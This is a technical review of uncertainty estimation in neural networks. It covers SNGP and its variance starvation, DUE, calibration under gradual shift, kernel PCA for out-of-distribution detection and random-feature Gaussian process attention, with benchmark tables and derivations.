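If the training images cover all directions equally, high confidence keeps the variance just as high for training images as for novel ones, so the novelty test does not separate them. The test works only if the training images form tight clusters in few directions, and even then very high confidence reduces the contrast. Feature collapse also produces tight clusters, however, and a novel image has a high variance only if the network places it outside them.

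The weights also distort the ranking among familiar inputs. A training image with 50% confidence adds 250 times as much to P as one with 99.9%, so the variance falls most around ambiguous training images. A test based on the variance alone would rank inputs near them as the most familiar. The maximum softmax probability partly hides this effect, because ambiguous images get a low confidence anyway.

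The amplitude σ could make starvation much worse. In the published formulas, σ multiplies the features before they enter P, so an amplitude of 20 multiplies every eigenvalue of the sum in P by 400. For equal coverage and 99.9% confidence, only 5% of the prior variance would remain instead of 95%. If a program applies the amplitude to the variance after computing it, the table's values change only by a constant factor.

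For large tasks such as ImageNet, Liu and colleagues replace the sum in P with a moving average over batches. At each step, the program multiplies P by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the current batch's contribution. By their formula, P settles at the average contribution of one batch, regardless of the size of the training set, although they describe it as converging to the full sum. The starting matrix also fades, so directions without data get a very large variance. The moving average keeps the variance from shrinking as data accumulate, but it cannot restore the ranking if the data cover all directions equally.

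Implementations may also differ in the weights. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the SNGP covariance as (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹, without explicit factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the rows of Ψ are the plain features, every image has weight 1, and equal coverage would leave only 2% of the prior variance.

The most direct experiment on this question is a one-dimensional regression by van Amersfoort and colleagues. They trained SNGP on 1,000 and on one million points from the same distribution, which has a gap between −3 and 3. The uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty at the data. This confirms that SNGP can suffer from variance starvation, in which the uncertainty away from the data collapses as the training set grows. The experiment does not show whether classifiers are equally affected. Every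 point counts fully in regression, but a classifier gives less weight to confidently predicted points when it computes uncertainty, which might protect it.

One could settle this for a trained classifier with the same check as for other random-feature GPs, which compares the average diagonal entry of P⁻¹ with the variance of held-out familiar images. One could then compare the AUROC from v(x) alone with the AUROC from the logits without the divisor. Liu and colleagues published neither comparison.

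### DUE: inducing points instead of random features

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed an alternative, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). It keeps the residual network and spectral normalization, which it also applies to the batch normalization layers. It replaces the random features with a sparse GP whose inducing points lie in the representation. A sparse GP keeps its prior variance far from these points. In the regression with a gap, DUE's uncertainty was similar with 1,000 and with a million observations.

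The program runs a random subset of the training images through the network, clusters their representations and uses the cluster centres as the initial inducing points. The initial lengthscale is the average distance between the representations. Training then adjusts the network, the inducing points and the lengthscale together. For CIFAR-10, ten inducing points were enough, and each pass through the data took only about 4% longer than with an ordinary network.

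When van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well methods distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.932 for a plain network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE's accuracy was 95.6%, slightly below the plain network's 96.2%. They attribute DUE's higher AUROC to its better GP approximation. However, Liu and colleagues later obtained 0.960 with SNGP on the same datasets, so differences in training and scoring may matter as much as the approximation. For nearly all methods, including DUE and SNGP, van Amersfoort and colleagues used the entropy of the class probabilities as the score, which again mixes the variance with the logits.

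A medical test with about 750 patients used the variance itself. The model estimated how much each patient would benefit from a treatment and passed the 10% of cases with the highest variance to an expert. The typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it chose the cases for the expert at random. With an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14.

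DUE is harder to apply to tasks with many classes. Liu and colleagues consider GPs of this type too computationally demanding for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, whereas SNGP can use one matrix for all the classes.

### SNGP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use SNGP, especially in medicine. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses it to distinguish types of lung cancer on tissue slides. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trains it on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques and tests it on other datasets. SNGP's class probabilities were more spread out on the unfamiliar images, while a plain network remained overconfident. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) adapts the method to particle accelerators and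 allows the noise to vary between inputs.

A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), counts SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network. It also notes that SNGP represents uncertainty only in the last layer and so misses the disagreement between networks that learned different representations from the same data. Combining several SNGPs adds this information, which may be why the ensemble of SNGPs did best in the 2022 experiments.

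The best recent evidence about the variance itself comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues' *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outputs from known distributions over functions, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty at every input. They then measured how well 17 methods ranked the inputs by the uncertainty that more data could remove. An SNGP with varying noise was one of the two best methods, with a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for a GP on an unconstrained network.

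Spectral normalization helped more clearly here than it had on CIFAR-10. Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural network methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that derive their uncertainty from a single network's representation. Strong weight decay, which also keeps weights small, raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization made no difference for ensembles and other methods based on disagreement between models.

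Wizgall and colleagues also tested novelty detection by training models on chemical measurements of white wines and using red wines as the novel inputs. SNGP's AUROC was 0.976, slightly below the 0.982 of a simple Mahalanobis distance to the training data. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to chance, while an ensemble of networks reached 0.666. The selected wines still differed clearly, since a classifier trained on examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC of 0.954. SNGP detected the red wines by their distance from the training data, and it missed unusual combinations of measurements that were no farther away than familiar ones.

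## Calibration of SNGP and similar methods under gradual shift

Most tests of SNGP compare familiar inputs with inputs from a different dataset. Deployed models often face slower changes, such as fading daylight or a lens that gets dirty, which gradually reduce their accuracy. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the uncertainty from SNGP and five related methods still indicates which predictions are wrong under such changes. All six methods estimate uncertainty with a single pass through one network. SNGP did best of the six, but ensembles of networks and repeated passes with dropout usually did better.

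### What the test measures

Postels and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely than usual. The ECE compares probabilities with outcomes, but most of these methods give only a score, such as a distance. The researchers therefore use the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

Their other measure is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). They sort the predictions from most to least certain and, for each k, divide the accuracy of the k most certain predictions by the overall accuracy. The lift is the average of these ratios, minus 1. Dividing it by the lift of a perfect ordering gives the rAULC, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative if the more certain predictions are wrong more often.

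Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the wrong prediction is the third most certain, the AUROC is 0.67 and the rAULC is 0.56. If it is the second most certain, the AUROC falls to 0.33 and the rAULC to −0.11.

The six methods differ in where the score comes from and in how they discourage feature collapse:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty score | Protection against feature collapse |
|---|---|---|
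| SNGP | Class logits | Spectral normalization |
| DUQ | Distance to the nearest class centre | Penalty on the network's gradients |
| DDU | Density of the representation, one Gaussian per class | Spectral normalization |
| MIR | Density of the representation, a mixture of Gaussians | Network must be able to reconstruct its input |
| DCU | Density of the representation, one Gaussian per class | Pretraining to tell individual images apart |
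| PostNet | Density of the representation, a flexible model per class | Training favours spread-out representations |

The three baselines were the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, dropout, and an ensemble of separately trained networks. Softmax entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off. For dropout and the ensemble, the score measures how much the predictions disagree.

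### Corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on versions of the test images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They pooled all severities of a corruption, including the clean images, and averaged the results over corruptions and five training runs. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on novel images:

| Method | Errors, CIFAR-10-C: AUROC | Errors, CIFAR-10-C: rAULC | Errors, CIFAR-100-C: AUROC | Novel images, SVHN: AUROC | Novel images, CIFAR-100: AUROC |
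|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
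| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | – | – |

SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on both measures and both datasets. It took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for ten dropout passes and 0.36 for a plain network.

The conclusion that these methods detect novel images well rests mainly on DCU, SNGP and MIR. DDU did badly, although *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which introduced it, reported that it matched an ensemble and beat SNGP on several OOD benchmarks. The version in this test may have been poorly trained, so its results under shift deserve less weight. DUQ was also at a disadvantage because the version tested had no protection against feature collapse. Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularization strength by its loss on familiar data, and the best value for DUQ was zero.

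SNGP's settings for CIFAR-10 list only 10 "hidden dimensions" for the GP layer. If this means 10 random features, compared with the 1,024 that Liu and colleagues used, ten clusters of training images could cover every feature direction and leave almost no variance to distinguish novel images. SNGP's good results would then come from the logits used to calculate its score.

### Street scenes at dusk and in the rain

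In the second part of the study, networks labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. Postels and colleagues applied the same GP layer at each pixel and measured how well the uncertainty separated incorrectly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones. They left out DCU and PostNet as impractical, and DUQ did not converge on this task.

One test applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The other used the driving simulator CARLA. The networks trained on midday scenes from four simulated towns. In one series of shifted scenes, the sun dropped step by step from overhead to 5° below the horizon, and in another, the rain increased in four steps. The routes and objects stayed the same, so only light and weather changed.

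| Method | Cityscapes, AUROC | Cityscapes, rAULC | CARLA, AUROC | CARLA, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

SNGP outperformed softmax entropy under artificial corruptions but scored marginally lower on both measures in CARLA, the more realistic test. Postels and colleagues' conclusion that SNGP was consistently better therefore holds only for the artificial corruptions. Dropout fell from first place on Cityscapes to below softmax entropy in CARLA, where DDU's uncertainty became slightly worse than random. These results suggest that a method's rank under artificial corruptions is a weak predictor of its rank under changing light and weather.

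In example images with the sun below the horizon, the models labelled the sky as a building, and the plain network was the most confident in this mistake. The published uncertainty maps are rescaled separately for each image, so they show which parts of a scene were most uncertain but not whether overall uncertainty was higher than at midday. An alarm with a fixed threshold depends on that overall level.

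### Stronger regularization did not reliably help

If preserving distances improves uncertainty estimates, stronger regularization should improve them further. Postels and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on the same digits rotated by up to 180°. The rank correlation between regularization strength and rAULC was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. They saw a clear benefit only for MIR, which does not rely on distances between inputs. For the methods that preserve distances, regularization also had no consistent effect on detecting novel images.

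They suspect the cause is pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what an image depicts. The choice of test may also have added noise. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and no novelty score can identify that error.

Spectral normalization did help in the regression tests of Wizgall and colleagues, and for two of the methods the benefit grew with the depth of the network. Those tests used tables of measurements instead of images, which may explain the difference.

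### Why good detection does not carry over

DCU was the best detector of novel images, with an AUROC of 0.992 on SVHN, but it was barely better than softmax entropy at finding errors. Dropout had the best AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.885 for novelty on SVHN. The two tasks differ because a house number is novel whatever class the network assigns it, while a darkened photograph of a cat counts as an error only if the network misclassifies it.

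The hidden representation encodes both an image's class and other properties, such as brightness. Suppose that a dark photograph lies two lengthscales from the nearest training image, in a direction that does not affect the class, and a blurred photograph lies half a lengthscale from a training image, in the direction of another class. With the one-point formula and s² = 0.01, the GP's variance is 0.98 for the dark image and 0.23 for the blurred one, although the network is more likely to misclassify the blurred one.

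Postels and colleagues give this explanation for the poor results of density-based methods. SNGP's score comes from the class logits, so it also responds to ambiguity between classes. Postels and colleagues also suggest that all single-pass methods, including SNGP, do poorly because a single set of weights misses the disagreement between networks that an ensemble captures.

In ordinary networks, overconfidence under shift also has a geometric cause. A logit depends on the length of the representation and on its angle to the class's weight vector. According to *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), training makes the length large for every image because increasing it keeps lowering the loss. The length then barely changes under moderate corruption, so confidence stays high while accuracy drops.

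### Setting an alarm threshold

An operator cannot choose an alarm threshold from an AUROC, even one measured on shifted data, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank inputs, while an alarm compares each score with a fixed number. As the model gets worse, the share of errors among inputs scoring below the threshold grows, even if the ranking stays equally good.

The table illustrates this for two methods, one with SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C (0.833) and one with DDU's (0.673). Its values are based on three assumptions: the scores of right and wrong predictions follow Gaussians of equal width, these Gaussians do not change under shift, and the threshold flags 10% of right predictions.

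| Share of all predictions that are wrong | Flagged, AUROC 0.833 | Wrong among unflagged, AUROC 0.833 | Flagged, AUROC 0.673 | Wrong among unflagged, AUROC 0.673 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| 25% | 21% | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 32% | 34% | 18% | 45% |

With the better method, an operator who accepted a 3% error rate among unflagged predictions would get a 15% error rate after a moderate shift, while the alarm rate would less than double. With the weaker method, the alarm rate would rise only from 11% to 14%, which is easy to overlook.

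Thresholds on confidence have a similar problem. In results from Liu and colleagues, reprinted by Tian and colleagues, SNGP's accuracy fell from 95.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 74.6% on corrupted ones, where its ECE was 0.090. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is at most the ECE, so SNGP's average confidence on the corrupted images could have been as high as 84%. An alarm triggered by average confidence below 80% might not have gone off, even though about a quarter of the predictions were wrong. A plain network's accuracy on the corrupted images was 72.9%, and its average confidence could have been as high as 88%.

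Averaging over many inputs makes gradual shifts easier to detect. Suppose scores on familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and a shift raises every score by 0.5. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs flags only 13% of shifted ones. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the same shift moves it by five standard errors. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a camera system would need a longer window. A change in the average also does not show whether accuracy has fallen.

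To choose the threshold, developers can corrupt held-out data by increasing amounts and measure the error rate among unflagged predictions at each level. The CARLA results suggest that this test should include realistic changes as well as artificial ones. Developers can also measure accuracy directly by regularly labelling a small random sample of new inputs. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points at 85% accuracy.

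If the model keeps learning after deployment, its uncertainty may never reach the threshold. In an example from *probly*, a random forest learned from a stream of simulated loan applications. The forest's epistemic uncertainty rose briefly when the applicants changed abruptly from older people with high salaries to younger people with lower ones, but it hardly moved when the same change was spread over 1,000 applications. The forest was not a GP, but any model that updates quickly enough could behave the same way.

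### The position of SNGP's authors

Liu and colleagues present better calibration under shift as one of SNGP's main advantages. Postels and colleagues incorrectly state that Liu and colleagues had tested calibration only on familiar data. The 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues already included results on corrupted CIFAR-10.

Liu et al. and Postels et al. agree that SNGP does better than a plain network on corrupted photographs, but they differ on how it compares with an ensemble. Liu et al. found nearly equal ECEs for SNGP and the ensemble in their 2022 experiments, whereas Postels et al. found the ensemble better at identifying errors. Both findings can be true because ECE depends on the size of the stated probabilities, while the measure of error identification depends only on their order.

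Tian and colleagues improved calibration without spectral normalization or a GP layer. They split the length of the representation into a constant part and a part that depends on the input, then adjusted the constant on held-out familiar images. Their method's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.067, compared with 0.090 for SNGP.

### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent assessments of SNGP conflict. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* states that SNGP matches an ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, citing Liu and colleagues. In the November 2026 benchmark in *probly*, SNGP did worse than a plain network. The benchmark also includes selective prediction, in which a model rejects its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates.

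| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Plain network, rescaled logits | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

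Most differences between SNGP and the plain network are larger than the variation between runs. Even dividing a plain network's logits by a single fitted constant gave better results than SNGP in every column.

Some of SNGP's deficit may come from its settings. In another test, where models chose which examples to learn from, SNGP averaged 29% accuracy at recognising letters, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 93%. A gap that large suggests the SNGP classifier itself trained badly on that task.

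The choice of score can also greatly affect how well SNGP detects novel images. The benchmark draws several sets of logits from SNGP and measures how much the resulting predictions differ. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.884 with a score based on entropy, but 0.568 with a score that is zero whenever all draws agree on the most likely class. The second score did worse because the draws agreed on most images, novel or not.

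The medical study *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* is more favourable to SNGP. After training on blood cells, SNGP had AUROCs between 0.971 and 1.000 on six other datasets, including blood cells from another laboratory, compared with 0.386 to 0.957 for a plain network. After training on amyloid plaques, however, SNGP's AUROC was only 0.448 on plaques from another source, so it tended to be more confident about those images than about familiar ones. This is dangerous only if the classifier made more mistakes on the new plaques, and the study does not report its accuracy on them.

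None of these three works repeats the test with graded corruptions. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C at all five severities, but for a different model, a transformer with random-feature GPs inside it.

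## Kernel PCA: the same features with a different novelty score

SNGP requires changes to the network and a new training run. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) applied random Fourier features to already trained networks and replaced the GP's variance with a reconstruction error, which measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. This error does not collapse as data accumulate, and it detected novel photographs better than nearest-neighbour search, with far less computation. Unlike a variance, it does not estimate how wrong a prediction might be.

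### The algorithm

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. If familiar inputs vary mainly along a few directions, a large component along any other direction suggests novelty. Applied directly to the last-layer representations of an ImageNet classifier, this idea barely works, with an AUROC of 0.575. Kernel PCA applies it to nonlinear features of the data instead. Heiko Hoffmann used kernel PCA for novelty detection in 2007, and Fang and colleagues adapted it to neural networks as follows:

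1. Run each training image through the network and take the representation z just before the final layer.
2. Divide z by its length.
3. Compute M random Fourier features φ of the result, with one cosine and a random phase per frequency.
4. Subtract the average feature vector μ and find the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix.
5. Keep the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where q is the smallest number that accounts for a set share of the total variance.

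The score of a new input is the length of the part of its feature vector that the kept directions cannot reproduce. If the columns of U are the q kept eigenvectors,

e(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)‖

Without step 2, the AUROC on ImageNet fell to 0.506, which is practically chance. Fang and colleagues point out that familiar and novel images have representations of different lengths, which makes subtracting the training average misleading. The unscaled representations may also lie many lengthscales apart, in which case every image would look equally novel. After scaling, no two representations are more than 2 units apart.

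### Results on photographs

The larger test used a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The novel images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The smaller test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with novel images from five other datasets. The table gives averages over the novel datasets. "Novel accepted" is the share of novel images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

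| Score | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, novel accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, novel accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.820 | 67% | 0.909 | 58% |
| Energy (a smooth maximum of the logits) | 0.862 | 58% | 0.931 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 54% | 0.942 | 31% |
| PCA after scaling to unit length | 0.839 | 58% | 0.912 | 38% |
| Kernel PCA with random features | 0.875 | 49% | 0.950 | 27% |

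Kernel PCA had the best averages, but its results varied widely between datasets. With the ImageNet network, it accepted only 9% of the images from Textures but 73% of those from Places. The average was 49%, which is high for a safety check. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are novel, the detector flags about 51 of them, along with 495 familiar ones.

The network's training mattered more than the choice between kernel PCA and nearest neighbours. With a ResNet-50 trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together, AUROC on ImageNet rose to 0.929 for kernel PCA and 0.909 for nearest neighbours.

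The random features also add little when combined with a strong existing method. ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the representation, had an AUROC of 0.930 alone. Combining it with kernel PCA raised this to 0.960, but combining it with a linear PCA error divided by the representation's length gave 0.958.

### Cost against nearest-neighbour search

Nearest-neighbour search scores an image by its distance to the closest training image, so it has to store all 1,281,167 training representations. Fang and colleagues measured about 15.6 milliseconds per image and 20 GiB of storage for this method, compared with 0.086 milliseconds and 29 MiB for kernel PCA with 4,096 random features.

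In an extended version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported 0.464 milliseconds and 93 MiB for the same number of features. The extra 64 MiB is exactly the size of the 4,096 × 2,048 table of random frequencies at eight bytes per number, so the earlier figure probably didn't include that table. The other 29 MiB could hold about 930 directions, which suggests the detector kept less than a quarter of the 4,096 available. Even with the later figures, kernel PCA is over 30 times as fast as nearest-neighbour search and needs about 1/200 of the storage.

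### Sensitivity to the settings

The kernel's lengthscale has to suit the training data. If it is very short, the feature vectors of different images are nearly perpendicular, and no small set of directions can summarise them. If it is very long, the method behaves like linear PCA. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the kernel by hand and tuned its parameters carefully. Their sensitivity tests used the same novel datasets as the main results, so a user without suitable novel images for tuning may get a lower AUROC.

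In the 2025 experiments, Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a GP classifier to the labelled training representations and using its kernel width for kernel PCA. The AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.875 to 0.898 with half as many features, and the share of novel images accepted fell from 49% to 42%. A GP can therefore help choose the kernel even if its variance is not used as the novelty score.

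More random features improved detection on both benchmarks. Fang and colleagues set the number of features to twice the dimension of the representation for ImageNet and four times the dimension for CIFAR-10, partly to limit the time needed to find the eigenvectors. *Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features* (2017) compares in theory how the reconstruction errors of exact and random-feature kernel PCA converge. These errors are averages over inputs from the training distribution, so the comparison does not cover novel inputs.

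The random-feature version did best on ImageNet when it kept only enough directions to account for a moderate share of the variance. Fang and colleagues suggest that the useful information is concentrated in relatively few directions.

### Landmarks instead of random frequencies

The 2025 version also replaces the random features with features computed from the kernel values between an input and 2,048 training images, called landmarks, which play the same role as the inducing points of a sparse GP. Fang and colleagues chose the images with the lowest energy scores, which are the ones the classifier is least confident about. This raised the AUROC on ImageNet to 0.910. With randomly chosen landmarks it was 0.872, about the same as with random Fourier features, so the improvement came from the choice of landmarks.

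The landmark version was more sensitive to the kernel width, possibly because its feature vector approaches zero far from every landmark, where all the kernel values are close to zero. A novel input there can have a small reconstruction error just because its feature vector is short. Random Fourier feature vectors have about the same length everywhere, so they do not have this problem.

Neither version was consistently best. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, random-feature kernel PCA had an AUROC of 0.873, barely above the maximum softmax probability (0.871). The landmark version scored 0.889, but a Mahalanobis distance on scaled representations scored 0.913.

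*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, including the landmark version. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the landmark version was among the leading scores for moderately novel images with three of the four training sets. Other scores led on a convolutional network trained from scratch, whose representations formed much tighter class clusters.

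### From reconstruction error to GP variance

The reconstruction error and the variance of a random-feature GP use the same directions but weight them differently. To see this, leave out the subtraction of μ for now. Let u_j be the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ and λ_j their eigenvalues. Since the data reduce the uncertainty along u_j from 1 to 1/(1 + λ_j/s²), the GP variance is

v(x) = Σ (u_jᵀφ(x))² · s²/(s² + λ_j)

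The squared reconstruction error is

e(x)² = Σ (u_jᵀφ(x))², summed over the discarded directions only

The GP's weight falls gradually from 1 for directions without data towards 0 for directions with a lot of data, and is one half where λ_j = s². The reconstruction error's weight is 1 for discarded directions and 0 for kept ones. The two scores agree if every kept eigenvalue is far above s² and every discarded one far below it.

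The link to the GP still holds when the mean μ is subtracted from the features. The corresponding GP adds to the function an unknown constant with a very wide prior. Its variance has the same form, with φ(x) − μ in place of φ(x) and the eigenvalues of the centred features. It also includes an extra term, s²/n, which is the same for every input.

In an example with three directions, s² = 1 and 100 training inputs, the eigenvalues are 90, 9 and 1, so the GP weights are 1/91, 1/10 and 1/2. The table gives both scores for four inputs. It also gives the GP variance after 10,000 training inputs in the same proportions, when the eigenvalues are 9,000, 900 and 100.

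| Input | Squared components | GP variance, n = 100 | GP variance, n = 10,000 | Squared error, 2 directions kept | Squared error, 1 direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (average training input) | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.0014 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.0012 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.411 | 0.0080 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

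When kernel PCA keeps two directions, both scores rank D highest and A lowest, but they rank B and C differently. B lies mostly along the second direction, which the GP score discounts partly and the kernel PCA score discounts completely. If kernel PCA keeps only one direction, it gives B and D the same score, even though the training data vary nine times as much along B's main direction as along D's.

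*SPECTRA* (2026), a system for monitoring structures for damage, addresses this weakness by computing a second index, a Hotelling-type statistic that compares the input's component along each kept direction with that direction's eigenvalue. The GP variance roughly combines the two indices. Where λ_j is much larger than s², the variance weights direction j by about s²/λ_j, so the kept directions contribute about s² times a Hotelling statistic.

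De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012), in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels*, had already put both kinds of weighting into one family of methods for estimating the region that data occupy. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, their gradual version gives the score

1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + nαI)⁻¹k(x)

This is the GP variance with s² = nα. Another member of the family uses a slightly smoothed cut-off. The estimated region provably converges to the true one if α shrinks towards zero, but no faster than about log n/√n. A GP with fixed noise variance has α = s²/n, which shrinks too fast for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires a kernel that can separate the region from its surroundings. The exponential kernel can do this for any closed region, but the squared exponential cannot. This is consistent with the earlier finding that even an exact GP with the squared exponential kernel can lose its variance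 far from dense data.

The derivation also casts doubt on one of Fang and colleagues' comparisons. In a test with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they found that kernel PCA detected novel images less well with the exact kernel than with random features. Their printed formula for the exact version leaves out the division by √λ_j that turns kernel values into components. It also omits the part of φ(x) outside the span of all the training features, which is what the variance of a noise-free GP measures. The test therefore does not show that the approximation itself improves detection.

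### Ranking without an error size

Kernel PCA avoids variance starvation because it chooses directions by their share of the total variance. In the example, a hundred times as much data reduced the GP variance at D from 0.411 to 0.008, but the reconstruction errors did not change. This helps on ImageNet, where training images outnumber the 4,096 features by more than 300 to 1. Kernel PCA could not rank inputs either if those images covered all directions equally, because every direction would have the same share of the variance. Real representations cover the directions very unevenly.

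The size of the reconstruction error does not indicate how far the predicted output may be from the true one. The GP's standard deviation at D is 0.64 with 100 training inputs and 0.09 with 10,000. If the model's assumptions hold, its predictions at D with 10,000 inputs are accurate, even though D is still unlike most of the training data. The squared reconstruction error of 0.8 measures only how unusual D is. A maintenance engineer could not turn it into a margin around a bearing's predicted life, and calibration tests that divide errors by a predicted standard deviation do not apply to it.

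Users can still set an alarm threshold from held-out familiar inputs, for example to flag 5% of them, but an alarm does not show whether the prediction is wrong. *SPECTRA* similarly warns that a large index may indicate novelty but does not prove damage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, on both types of network, simple scores based on class probabilities worked best for finding misclassified images from the familiar distribution.

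A deployed model could compute both the reconstruction error and the GP variance from the same eigenvectors, using the reconstruction error to flag unusual inputs and the variance to estimate its prediction error. Fang and colleagues did not report the AUROC of the GP variance on their features, so their results do not show whether kernel PCA's sharp cut-off ranks novel images better than the GP's gradual weights.

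## Random-feature Gaussian processes inside transformer attention

SNGP and kernel PCA compare a new input with the training set. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* instead places a GP inside a transformer, where it compares the parts of a single input with one another. The method, RFF-GPA, gives a variance for every part of the input, and its computation grows only linearly with the input's length. It improved calibration on several tasks. However, the variance measures how poorly a part fits the rest of the input, not how much the part differs from the training data, and the paper does not test whether the variance can detect novel inputs.

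### Attention as GP regression

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or small square patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. Attention layers pass information between tokens. For each token, the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is a weighted average of all the tokens' values, with larger weights on those whose keys are more similar to that token's query. Each layer usually has several heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. Ordinary attention computes these outputs without measuring their uncertainty.

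The mean of a GP is also a weighted sum, of observed outputs. RFF-GPA follows earlier work in treating the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs. For one component v of the values,

mean = K_QK (K_KK + s²I)⁻¹ v

variance = diagonal of K_QQ − K_QK (K_KK + s²I)⁻¹ K_KQ

K_QK holds the kernel values between queries and keys, and the other matrices follow the same pattern. These are the exact GP formulas, with the L tokens of one input in place of the n training examples. The layer draws a random output with this mean and variance and passes it on. Averaging the class probabilities over several runs of the network then lowers the confidence wherever the draws lead to different answers.

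Inverting the L × L matrix takes about L³ operations. RFF-GPA replaces the kernel with M random Fourier features per head, using a sine and a cosine for each frequency, so it only has to invert an M × M matrix. The total work is about L·M², which for 4,096 tokens and 64 features is about 4,000 times less than L³.

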